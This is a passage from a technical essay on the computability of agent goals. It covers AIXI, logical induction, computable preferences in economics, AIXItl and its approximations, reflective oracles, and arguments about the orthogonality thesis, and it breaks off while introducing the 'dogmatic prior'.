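A goal about the world needs scores that can differ between programs with the same percepts. Suppose one program simulates a diamond and another simulates a glass copy that passes every test the agent could perform. Both programs produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, but an agent that wants diamonds should score them differently.

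But reading internal states also separates programs that we would want to treat alike. Two programs could simulate the same room with the same diamond, one of them a thousand times more slowly. With a discount for each machine step, the slow version scores almost nothing. Discounting by simulated time removes this difference, but then a program may stall before the next simulated second, and deciding whether it will is again the halting problem. Programs could also store the same atoms as a list, as a set of fields or in compressed form, and a function that looks for diamonds in one format may miss them in the others. A designer can't solve this by first grouping programs with the same output, since Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether two programs have the same output.

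### Newer attempts

The utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter analysed in 2025 score histories, so their analysis does not take the question of diamonds further than Heinisch and Mennen did. Other researchers have looked for a single description of the world that would work for every hypothesis. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* points out that it is unclear even what sort of mathematical object a utility function about the world should take as its input.

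*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, proposes an answer. In this theory, every universe has one correct description, and there are methods for translating other descriptions into it. The correct description lists the results of computations, such as whether 13,872,901,381 is prime or how an exact simulation of someone's brain would respond to a kiss, and specifies which of those computations the universe runs. A goal about minds fits this format fairly naturally if a mind is a computation.

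Infra-Bayesian physicalism originally allowed only goals for which running more computations is never worse. Under any such goal, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world is never bad, whatever happens in it. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) changes the definitions to remove this restriction.

In Ogren's version, the agent tracks a finite set of computations, which someone has to choose. To give such an agent the diamond goal, a designer would have to say which computations a universe runs when it contains a diamond but not when it contains only a picture of one.

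## Must an agent be able to compute its utility function in order to pursue the goal?

The proposals for a diamond goal mostly looked for a function that takes a complete description of a world and returns a score. It seems natural to require that a program can compute this function, since otherwise the agent couldn't use it. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski calls this position "reductive utility" and rejects it. In this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and preferences are a computable function from worlds to numbers.

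The main reason for requiring computability is practical. If an agent can use its utility function only by feeding in candidates and reading off the scores, a function that never returns a score is useless to it. Demski also makes the case by asking what it would mean for a computable agent to have preferences that no program can compute.

The practical argument proves less than it seems to, because an agent never has a complete infinite history to score. To choose between actions, it needs to estimate how well things will go after each one. These estimates can be easy even when the score is uncomputable, as when the agent can press the button today. With AIXI's discounted reward, the score is easy to compute but the estimates are hard.

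### Valuing events instead of worlds

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, starts from such estimates. Its basic objects are events, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "someone will press the button this week", which an agent can join with "and", "or" and "not". Each event A has a probability, P(A), and a desirability, V(A), which measures how good it would be for A to be true. If A and B can't both happen, then

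V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The standard theory assigns utilities to worlds, then averages them to get the value of an event. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework there may be no worlds, because a world would be a maximally specific event and the axioms assume that every event splits into more specific ones.

This would help with diamonds, because "there are many diamonds" can have its own desirability, alongside events about quarks, so nobody has to write a diamond detector that works on quarks. Kosoy, who reviewed Demski's essay, thinks this is only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language that describes events and how desirabilities change with observations, and include proofs that the resulting agent behaves well.

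In the button example, an agent can update its estimates without scoring complete histories. Suppose the agent assigns probability 2^(−(n+1)) to a first press on day n, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that nobody ever presses. As in Demski's version, a press is worth 10 and never pressing is worth −10.

| Days without a press | Probability of a press at some time | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
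| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The rows fit the averaging rule. On the first morning, "a press today" has probability 1/4 and desirability 10, and "no press today" has probability 3/4 and desirability −3.33. Their probability-weighted average is 0, as in the first row. After n days the probability of a press is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which can be computed with simple arithmetic. Pressing today is worth 10, so the agent presses at once.

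### A button that a random program presses

Kosoy doubts that this works often. The example needs probabilities that make the agent's expectations computable, and other computable probabilities don't.

Suppose coin flips choose a program at the start, and a device presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of any sequence of events over the first n days is computable, because a program can read at most n coin flips in n steps and we can try all 2ⁿ sequences of flips. But the probability that the device ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number, called Chaitin's constant or Ω, is uncomputable.

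Suppose we knew the first n binary digits of the halting probability Ω. We could run all programs in parallel, adding 2^(−length) to a total whenever one halted, until the total reached the number formed by those digits. The total would then be less than 2^(−n) below Ω. No program of n bits or fewer that was still running could ever halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω. So the first n digits of Ω would solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits.

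The same running total lets a program approach Ω from below, so the expected utility, 20Ω − 10, is lower semicomputable, like the values that Wyeth and Hutter obtained for AIXI with suitable utility functions. A designer could also write enough digits of Ω into the agent to meet any fixed margin of error. But no program can compute enough digits for every margin, and a different device could need different digits.

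In ordinary probability theory, the probability of "a press at some time" equals the infinite sum of the probabilities of a first press on day 1, on day 2 and so on. Demski's alternative is to let agents break this rule, since no agent can enforce it by checking finitely many of its beliefs. The agent could then give "a press at some time" any computable probability that is at least as high as every finite part of the sum.

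Suppose Ω is 0.6 and the agent chooses 0.9. It assigns the extra 0.3 to a press that happens on no particular day. No finite check would reveal a contradiction, but after a very long wait without a press, the agent would still put the probability of a future press near (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 75 per cent, when the correct probability was close to zero.

### Prices for unproved statements

An agent also needs a way to revise its estimates as it thinks. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one, because it requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating the digit. Demski's preferred version of the theory therefore relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical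 statements.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. A slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list each day. The traders are programs that choose what to buy and sell, and their computing time may grow only polynomially with the number of days.

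A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, counting every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and the theorem reaches the list on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day can lose at most about $5, but after day 10 it gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor can't have such prices. Its price for a sentence also can't swing endlessly between 40 and 60 cents, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Prices therefore converge, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the limit they satisfy the laws of probability.

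They also give an algorithm that produces such prices by combining more and more traders each day and finding prices at which their combined strategy can't make a significant profit. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously as prices change. Otherwise a sentence like "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above.

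The prices can also be used to estimate unknown numbers. If a formula defines a single number X between 0 and 1, the estimate on day n is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". On day 4, prices of 90, 70, 50 and 10 cents would give an estimate of 0.55. The estimates converge even if no program can compute X. Garrabrant and colleagues call X a logically uncertain variable, and Demski proposes that an agent's utility could be such a variable, without any function that scores worlds.

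### An agent that waits forever

The estimates converge, but not always to the right number. If no proof ever refutes a sentence, its price can't converge to zero, even if the sentence is false. If it did, a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. Each share might still pay $1, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit. For the same reason, the price of a true sentence that has no proof never converges to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both have beliefs that are consistent in the limit and become certain of every true "for all" statement as it sees more instances.

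Demski concedes that an agent of this kind could procrastinate forever if it had some reason to wait. One example uses a program, P, that searches for a contradiction in the mathematical theory behind the deductive process. The theory is consistent, so P never halts, but the theory can't prove this. Pressing the button is worth 10 after P halts and 5 before then, and never pressing it is worth −10.

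The price of "P halts" stays above zero, and the guarantees allow it to settle at, say, 90 cents. Waiting for P is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, even if the agent assumes it will never press unless P halts. Pressing now is worth 5, so the agent waits every day and ends up with −10.

The agent predicts the near future much better. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols contains a contradiction. The agent therefore expects P to halt only after an extraordinarily long time. If its goal discounted the future, it would press at once, because such a distant benefit would be worth almost nothing.

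Demski points out that the agent's belief is consistent, just as it is consistent to believe in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number. Some mathematical structures satisfy all the theory's axioms and have P halting after a nonstandard number of steps. Demski considers it an alignment problem if a system we build behaves this way, and leaves open what feedback would prevent it. Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction solves the procrastination paradox.

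### Computable choices in economics

Economists often start from an agent's choices or preferences and use a utility function to describe them. They can then ask whether a program could make the choices, and whether a computable preference always has a computable utility function.

Kramer proved in 1974 that a machine with finitely many internal states can't pick the best option from every finite menu if the agent ranks infinitely many options. *Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis, 1981) explains the proof. The machine would process infinitely many options in the same way, so its answers for them would all have the same length. Only finitely many answers have a given length, so the machine would have to give the same answer for two different options.

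Lewis extended the negative result to Turing machines and to a continuum of options. A rational choice rule can have a computable representation even though no program can make the choices. For example, suppose the options are whole numbers, and the agent likes all positive numbers equally and prefers them to 0. A menu contains 0, and also contains n if some program Q halts after exactly n steps. A program can check whether any given number is on the menu, and the preference is trivial to compute, but choosing correctly requires determining whether Q ever halts. Lewis returned to the subject in *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* (1985).

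Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, proved a more positive result about bundles of goods in computable quantities. They call a preference computable if a program can confirm that one bundle is strictly better than another whenever this is true. A preference is computable in this sense if and only if a computable utility function represents it.

The program generally can't confirm that two bundles are equally good. The same difficulty with ties makes exactly optimal AIMU only limit computable. Richter and Wong also point out that a computable utility function may have no computable best bundle within a budget. They prove that a computable best bundle exists if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

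The journal article *Computable preference and utility* (2000) followed. The result depends on how computable preference is defined, because Bridges and Richman had already given a computable counterexample to Debreu's classical theorem on the existence of utility functions in *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (1991).

### From ranking gambles to a computable utility function

These results concern options without risk, but a universal agent always faces uncertainty. The standard result for that case is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about an agent that ranks gambles. It assumes that:

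- The agent can compare any two gambles, and its ranking is transitive.
- If Q is at least as good as P, then this remains true when we mix both with the same third gamble in the same proportion.
- No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another, so if Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some mixture of P and R is no better than Q and some other mixture is no worse.

The agent then ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this function is computable. Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* adds conditions that guarantee it. Every outcome must be a limit of simple outcomes, and a program must be able to list the simple outcomes and compute the distances between them. The real numbers meet these conditions, with fractions as the simple outcomes, and so do infinite strings of 0s and 1s, such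 as the histories of button presses.

A simple gamble has finitely many simple outcomes and fractional probabilities. The preference is "computable continuous" if small changes to gambles don't reverse a strict preference and a program can, for any simple gamble, list the gambles that are strictly better and those that are strictly worse. (For a continuum of gambles, the program lists small regions that together cover them.)

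Lopez-Wild proves that an agent with such preferences has a computable utility function. The proof assigns utility 0 to a simple gamble, R, and utility 1 to a better one, S. To test whether a gamble D has utility above 0.7, a program compares D with a mixture that gives S with probability 0.7 and R with probability 0.3. If D is strictly better, the program eventually confirms this. Repeating the test with finer fractions gives D's utility to any precision. The resulting function is unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

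Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse: a computable utility function yields computable continuous preferences if the space of outcomes is computably compact. A space is computably compact if, whenever a program lists regions that together cover it, another program can find a finite number of those regions that also cover it. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds without this condition.

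The proof uses compactness only to get a computable bound on utility. Every bounded function has a whole-number bound, so the same argument seems to cover all bounded computable utility functions. Unbounded utility functions can't satisfy the full converse, because some gambles would have infinite or undefined expected utility.

The theorem does not apply to the button goal because the agent's ranking of gambles is discontinuous, like its utility function. The agent prefers a press, however late, to a 50 per cent chance of a press, and it prefers that chance to no press. An agent that satisfies the theorem's assumptions for all gambles over complete histories therefore can't have this goal. This does not rule out the goal for Demski's agent, which has to rank only the events it can think about, and these need not include complete infinite histories.

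Even when the theorem applies, the agent need not consult a utility function. Lopez-Wild notes that many economists and some philosophers treat utility only as a description of behaviour, in which the agent acts as if it maximised a certain function. Others treat utility as something in the agent's mind. The theorem establishes that some program computes the function, but not that the agent runs that program.

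### A goal for every policy

If a utility function only has to describe behaviour, goals may be too cheap. For any computable policy π, we can give a history h the score

U(h) = Σ over steps t of 3^(−t) · (1 if the action at step t is the one π prescribes, otherwise 0)

This utility function is the discounted number of steps on which the agent followed π. A program that reads only the first six steps can approximate it with an error below 0.001. Following π gives the highest possible utility, 1/2, in any environment that continues forever.

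Following π is best even in an environment that ends the interaction because the agent follows π. An agent that departed from π at step t to survive would lose 3^(−t) and could gain at most half as much from all later steps.

Every computable policy maximises some computable utility function, whether it plays chess well or always moves left. The rule-following goal in Armstrong's draft is similar, but it lacks the discount that makes the utility function computable.

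If having a computable goal means only maximising some computable function, then saying that a computable agent has one tells us nothing about the agent, and no agent could fail at its goal. For example, the agent that waits forever for P to halt gets a perfect score on the function that rewards its own policy, even though it gets the worst outcome for the button goal.

We usually expect a goal to help us predict what an agent would do if its beliefs changed. From the short description "wants the button pressed and expects P to halt", we can predict that the agent would press at once if it became certain that P would never halt. We can't predict this from U without the policy π itself, because U only repeats what π does after each history. If we put U into AIXI's formula, the agent follows π whatever it predicts about the world, whereas an agent that wants paperclips acts differently when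 its predictions change.

Preferences over gambles also specify a goal more precisely than a policy does. Every policy maximises a constant utility function, so π is optimal both for that function and for U. But an agent with the constant function is indifferent between all gambles, while one with U prefers a higher chance of acting as π prescribes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fixes utility up to a choice of scale only because it assumes a complete ranking of gambles, including many that the agent will never face.

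Functions like U are also poor evidence that intelligence and goals vary independently, because the goal already contains all of the agent's skill. An agent needs no intelligence to maximise the function for "always go left". To maximise the function for an expert chess policy, it only has to run that policy, which contains all the chess skill needed.

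## Can one computable agent pursue every computable goal?

A program that only runs an expert chess policy is very good at one goal and useless for the rest. AIXI is a single formula meant to serve whatever goal the rewards express. Defenders of orthogonality can appeal to either kind of agent, but the chess program fits the claim that for every goal there is a capable agent, while AIXI fits the claim that one agent is capable at every goal. The difference is like that between every lock having a key and one key opening every lock.

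The orthogonality thesis requires only that, for each goal, some agent could pursue it. Armstrong's argument from AIXI supports this with a stronger claim, that the same agent could pursue any goal it is given. AIXI is incomputable, so it matters whether some program could take its place.

### A goal that defeats each agent

No computable agent can pursue every computable goal, as the environment from the proof that AIXI is incomputable also shows. This environment rewards only agents that depart from a given program, p, so an agent that runs p never gets any reward. For example, if the only actions are left and right and p starts by going left, an agent that always goes right gets the full reward at every step. The same holds with left and right swapped.

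For every computable agent, there is a computable environment in which it gets the lowest possible reward and a trivial agent gets the highest. No computable agent is therefore capable at every goal. But each of these goals still has a capable agent, since the trivial agent achieves it.

Choosing actions at random helps p only a little. The environment can estimate the probability of each action and give a reward of 1 for the less likely one. The agent then averages at most about 1/2 per step, while a program that makes the same estimate and takes the less likely action gets 1 every time.

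The environment that defeats p has to contain a copy of p, so each agent has its own bad environment. An agent can fail in that environment and still do well in almost all others.

An agent that has to learn its goal from rewards is at a disadvantage here, and the answer changes if a designer supplies the goal and a description of the world. Suppose a planner is given the text of a program, g, that computes a utility function over histories. In a known computable environment with finitely many actions and percepts, a finite search is enough to bring the planner within any chosen margin of the best achievable utility, as it is for discounted reward. One program can therefore pursue every computable goal in this setting, though it would need an impractical amount of computation.

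The same method does not defeat the planner. Let g score a history 1 if its first action differs from the one the planner picks when given g, and 0 otherwise. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text.) To score a history, g must run the planner on g, which must run g, and so on forever. So g never returns a score and is not a computable utility function. The planner hangs on g, but it is only required to work on descriptions of computable utility functions.

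If the designer adds a time limit, after which the planner picks some action anyway, the planner always halts, so g also halts and is a computable goal. The planner scores 0 on g, while one of the two policies "always left" and "always right" scores 1. Any planner that always halts therefore fails at some easy goal. A planner that succeeds at every computable goal must run forever on some descriptions that appear to define a computable goal but don't.

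### Broad skill takes a long program

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a related result about programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, and it may use unlimited time and data.

Every computable sequence has a predictor only slightly longer than the sequence's own program. This predictor counts the symbols so far, runs the program one symbol further and prints the result. But for every predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step, because a program only slightly longer than the predictor can run it and print the opposite of each guess.

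Together these facts imply that a predictor must be at least about n bits long to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can print. If it were much shorter, the sequence that defeats it would have a program shorter than n bits, so the predictor would fail on a sequence it is supposed to learn. The required length depends on the range of sequences the predictor learns, not on how complicated any one of them is. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 is short, but it learns any sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever.

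Legg also shows that a predictor of about n bits is enough. It stores the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To guess the next symbol, it runs all programs of up to n bits until as many as the stored count have each printed one more symbol than it has seen. It then picks one whose output matches the sequence so far and guesses that program's next symbol. Programs that eventually stop may cause wrong guesses early on, but only finitely many. For n = 1,000 the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant, nearly all of them for the stored count.

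The sequences that require long predictors are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short program can learn every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large n. It runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and copies the prediction of one that matches the sequence so far. A faster-growing computable limit would also work. If our world is never that slow to compute, the need for longer predictors to learn more sequences may not matter in practice, at least when computing time is not a constraint.

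For any consistent system of axioms, there is a number m such that, for any n above m, no one can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity n. Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it and print the predictor it describes. But every predictor that learns all these sequences is at least about n bits long, so no short program can print one.

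Legg extends these conclusions to agents that maximise reward, because such agents have to predict their rewards. A predictor for one sequence need be no more complex than the sequence, but a predictor for all sequences up to some complexity must be as complex as the most complex of them. The same difference in complexity exists between a separate agent for each goal and one agent for all goals.

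### AIXItl and provable estimates

Hutter designed AIXItl to be as general as a computable agent can be. It limits the length of its programs to l and their running time to t, and it also limits the length of proofs. At every step, each program prints an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

A program could win every time by printing an enormous number. Hutter therefore admits only programs that come with a proof that their estimates are never too high. The true value, for this purpose, is the reward that AIXI's mixture predicts for an agent that continues with that program. The procedure is:

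1. Write out every string of the permitted proof length, check which ones are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its value, and keep those programs.
2. Discard any program longer than l.
3. At each step, run every remaining program on the history for time t. If a program has not finished, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, and repeat from step 3 with the new percept.

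Steps 1 and 2 happen only once, but with proofs of 1,000 bits they take roughly 10³⁰⁷ operations. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program, so these steps usually take far more computation than acting does.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This is a narrower claim than Armstrong's phrase "approximate AIXI's efficiency" suggests. Step 1 excludes any program that acts very well but has no short proof of its merits. Hutter accepts that such programs may exist, though he doubts that producing good actions and justifying them can be completely separated in complex cases.

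Each estimate also applies to an agent that stays with one program, but AIXItl chooses again at every step. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. Suppose a button pays 1 the first time the agent presses it. Program E presses on even days and program O on odd days. E gives an estimate of 0.9 on odd days and 0.8 on even days, and O does the reverse. None of these estimates has to be too high, since either program alone would soon press. But AIXItl follows the program with the higher estimate, which is O on even days and E on odd days, so it never presses.

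Larger limits help because they admit programs with better estimates. If the goal is discounted by 0.9 a day, no program that waits until tomorrow can have a valid estimate above 0.9. AIXItl therefore presses once some program that presses today has a provable estimate above 0.9. Without discounting, the two choices differ in value only by the small probability that the interaction stops overnight, so the estimates would have to be far more precise.

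A program can approach AIXI's values from below, so if it is stopped after any fixed number of steps, its estimate is not too high. A single proof covers every stopping time, and the estimate approaches the best achievable value as the number of steps grows. If the estimates could both rise and fall, as can happen with negative rewards, the program might stop on one that is too high, and no such proof would exist. The only safe output would then be 0.

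To give AIXItl another goal, a designer replaces expected reward with expected utility in the statement that the proofs must establish and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. If the utility function meets Wyeth and Hutter's conditions, lower bounds can approach the best value. Some goals can be approximated only by guesses that may be too high or too low. The procedure still runs for these goals, but it is not guaranteed to find a good program with a useful estimate.

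Even when the goal is to maximise reward, Hutter only expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as its time and length limits grow, and Leike denies that it converges to AIXI.

### An approximation that runs

AIXItl is computable but impractical to run. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW), an agent that runs on ordinary computers. It plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining all of them, and it replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees.

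A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit of a percept from at most the last D bits of the history, where D is fixed. For each pattern of recent bits, it counts how often a 0 and a 1 came next. If 0 came next a times and 1 came next b times, it gives a 1 the probability (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1). With one 0 and three 1s, that is 3.5/5, or 0.7. Like AIXI, the agent gives simpler hypotheses more initial weight, which here means smaller trees.

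There are 26 tree shapes of depth 3 or less and 458,330 of depth 5 or less, so considering each tree separately quickly becomes impractical. Context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over all trees up to depth D by updating only about D counters for each bit, and the computation per step does not grow with the length of the history.

As in AIXI, the agent's goal is specified by a reward, a number in the percept. Veness and colleagues ran the agent on nine small problems, including a maze with a piece of cheese, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, simplified poker and a version of Pacman in which the player sees only its surroundings. Each problem has its own rule for rewards. In tic-tac-toe, the reward is 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss and −3 for an illegal move. The agent has to learn these rules from the rewards it receives, so a single program can pursue different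 goals.

MC-AIXI-CTW can pursue only goals that its suffix trees can model. Veness and colleagues prove that its predictions converge if the next percept depends in a fixed way on a limited number of recent steps and the maximum tree depth, D, is large enough. They also argue that its long-run average reward approaches the optimum if no mistake is irreversible, though they concede that this argument isn't fully rigorous. An agent could instead be rewarded whenever its action matches the next binary digit of π. A short program computes the digits, so AIXI can learn the rule, and an agent with that program built in collects every reward. Recent digits of π are not known to help predict the next one, so a mixture of suffix trees should do no better than guessing.

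| Agent | What it predicts with | Which goals it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Every lower semicomputable environment | Any reward rule that belongs to one of these environments |
| AIXItl | The same mixture, but only through provable estimates | Goals for which short programs have good provable estimates |
| MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW) | Suffix trees of limited depth | Reward rules that depend on recent history |

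### Worlds that contain an equal

Greater computing power does not remove every limit. AIXI's hypotheses leave out worlds that contain another AIXI, so it has no correct hypothesis for a game against an equally powerful opponent. Two computable players who try to predict each other by simulation face the same difficulty. Player 1 simulates player 2, who is simulating player 1, so neither simulation finishes.

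Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a known repeated game learn to play close to an equilibrium if each gives some positive probability, a grain of truth, to the strategies the others use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best response to any reasonable beliefs about the class.

It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any belief about which member a player faces. One such class in the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of the strategies that cooperate until some chosen step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the best responses fall outside the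 class. They see this as typical, since an agent that considers all the members of a class usually has to be more powerful than any of them.

Their solution relies on a reflective oracle. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions programs can't, unrelated to Armstrong's question-answering AI. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some program prints 1 with probability greater than, say, 0.3, even if that second program also consults the oracle.

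This could lead to a version of the liar paradox. If a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints whichever is less likely according to the answer, any definite answer would be wrong. The definition avoids the contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number in the question. Here the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program prints 1 with probability one half, exactly the number in the question. If a program might never finish, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one answer or the other, always in the same way for the same program.

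An agent with access to the oracle can act optimally without recognising ties. Suppose left is worth 0.61 and right is worth 0.58. The agent considers a program that prints 1 with probability (0.61 − 0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.515 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The oracle must answer yes, so the agent goes left. If both actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but both actions are then optimal.

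Leike and colleagues then consider the class of all environments that a program with this oracle can produce. It includes all computable environments, the universal mixture over the class, and worlds containing agents that are optimal for that mixture. They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. An algorithm gives provisional answers to more and more questions with increasing precision, and backtracks whenever it can't extend its answers consistently. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer eventually becomes final. The oracle cannot solve the halting problem, and this construction would be impossible if it could.

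The trick that defeated every computable agent is much less effective here. Suppose an environment samples an action from the agent's own policy and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's actual action is different. A predictable agent would get no reward and could do better by changing its action, so a predictable policy can't be optimal. An agent that knows it is in this environment chooses each of the two actions with probability 1/2 and averages a reward of 1/2 per step. No other agent does better against the same random samples.

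An agent can have the correct hypothesis among those it considers and still never identify it. In an unknown game, a player that expects disaster from trying anything new may never learn that its usual moves are poor. Leike and colleagues describe two such players who repeat fixed moves forever in a penny-matching game, although both could do better. Players avoid this if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts optimally for it for a while. Their play then converges to an approximate equilibrium.

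Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the construction to more than two actions. They also fill a gap in the 2016 paper, which had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their strategies are limit computable, and the probability that they play a near-best response tends to 1 in every computable game, even when no player knows the rules at first.

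*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and removes the separation between agent and environment. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, using a prior over universes that include the agent. Reflective oracles again supply the grain of truth. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight. The agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to match its choice, so it cooperates.

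The constructions of Leike, Wyeth and their colleagues enlarge the set of worlds in which an agent can pursue AIXI's kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1, but they do not enlarge the set of goals.

### From an impossible designer to a buildable agent

Armstrong takes a different route from AIXI to agents that could exist. He imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent a goal G and having it build a feasible AI to pursue G. The super-agent would use all its impossible resources on the design, so the resulting AI should be as effective as a real agent with goal G can be. Orthogonality requires only that such an AI could exist, so it does not matter that its designer is impossible.

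This argument needs only some agent for each goal, so the results against a single agent for all goals do not apply to it. If G is "do something that program p would not do", the super-agent can build a machine whose first action differs from p's. The problem of equals does not arise either, because the new AI would be a program, and AIXI's hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain it.

But it is unclear how much the super-agent adds. A designer that can examine every possible design will find a good one if and only if one exists, so to know that the super-agent would succeed, we must already know that an efficient agent with goal G is possible. Armstrong makes a similar point about his list of seven claims that anyone who denies orthogonality must accept. These include that the super-agent would fail, that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years to work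 on the design, and that no training or evolution could produce the agent. They all follow from his first claim, that no efficient real-world algorithm has goal G, and in his words "merely serve to illustrate how strong the first claim actually is".

The list is most persuasive where we can draw on human experience. One of its seven claims is that a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G itself, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. He is surely right about making paperclips or diamonds, but the evidence is thinner for goals toward which nobody can measure progress.

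If there are finitely many actions and percepts, some program does nearly as well as possible on any continuous goal, and the proof doesn't need a super-agent. Such a goal has a best policy, and for any ε > 0 there is a number of steps, H, that determines the utility to within ε. A program can store the best policy's choices for those H steps in a finite table and act arbitrarily afterwards, losing at most about ε.

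The proof works even if no program can compute the utility function. The goal described earlier, for example, gives a utility of 2^(−n) for a press at step n if program n halts. To come within a millionth of the best score, the agent only needs a table recording which of the first 20 programs halt, which takes 20 bits. Some program contains the right 20 bits, even if nobody knows which one.

Armstrong also wants the algorithm to be efficient. If each percept has only 100 bits, a table covering every possible 44-step history needs about 2^4300 entries. A buildable agent has to compress its table into something like understanding, and neither the proof nor the thought experiment shows that this is possible for every G.

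It is also doubtful that the table has goal G. Armstrong informally suggests that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A table made for one environment does this only in situations its designer foresaw. The super-agent pursues G, and it would build a machine that represents nothing about G if that machine achieved G best.

Finally, the super-agent must have G before it can design anything. If the utility is an unlimited count of paperclips, AIXI's formula ranks no design above any other. Armstrong's other impossible adviser, a supercomputer outside the universe that understands physics, could avoid this problem if its physics limited the number of clips. Nobody has yet written the diamond goal in a form that AIXI's formula could use, so for that goal the thought experiment starts from an undefined agent.

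## Do limited computation or the choice of universal machine tie goals to intelligence?

Even when a goal fits into AIXI's formula, how well the agent pursues it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which the formula leaves open. AIXI weights each hypothesis by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on which machine runs the programs. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that this choice ties intelligence to particular goals. Others argue that limited computing power does.

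### How a bad machine can control AIXI

Universal machines resemble programming languages. A chess program can be very short in a language with a built-in chess command but may take thousands of bits in another. But any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a fixed program that translates between them. If the interpreter takes 200 bits, switching machines adds at most 200 bits to the length of any program.

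The choice of machine is therefore fairly harmless for prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, its number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the length of the sequence's shortest program. Changing the machine raises this bound by at most a constant. The predictor recovers from a bad start because it receives the actual next symbol regardless of its guess.

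An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never recover. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI. Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", works as follows:

1. Pick any computable policy π, such as "always go left", and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
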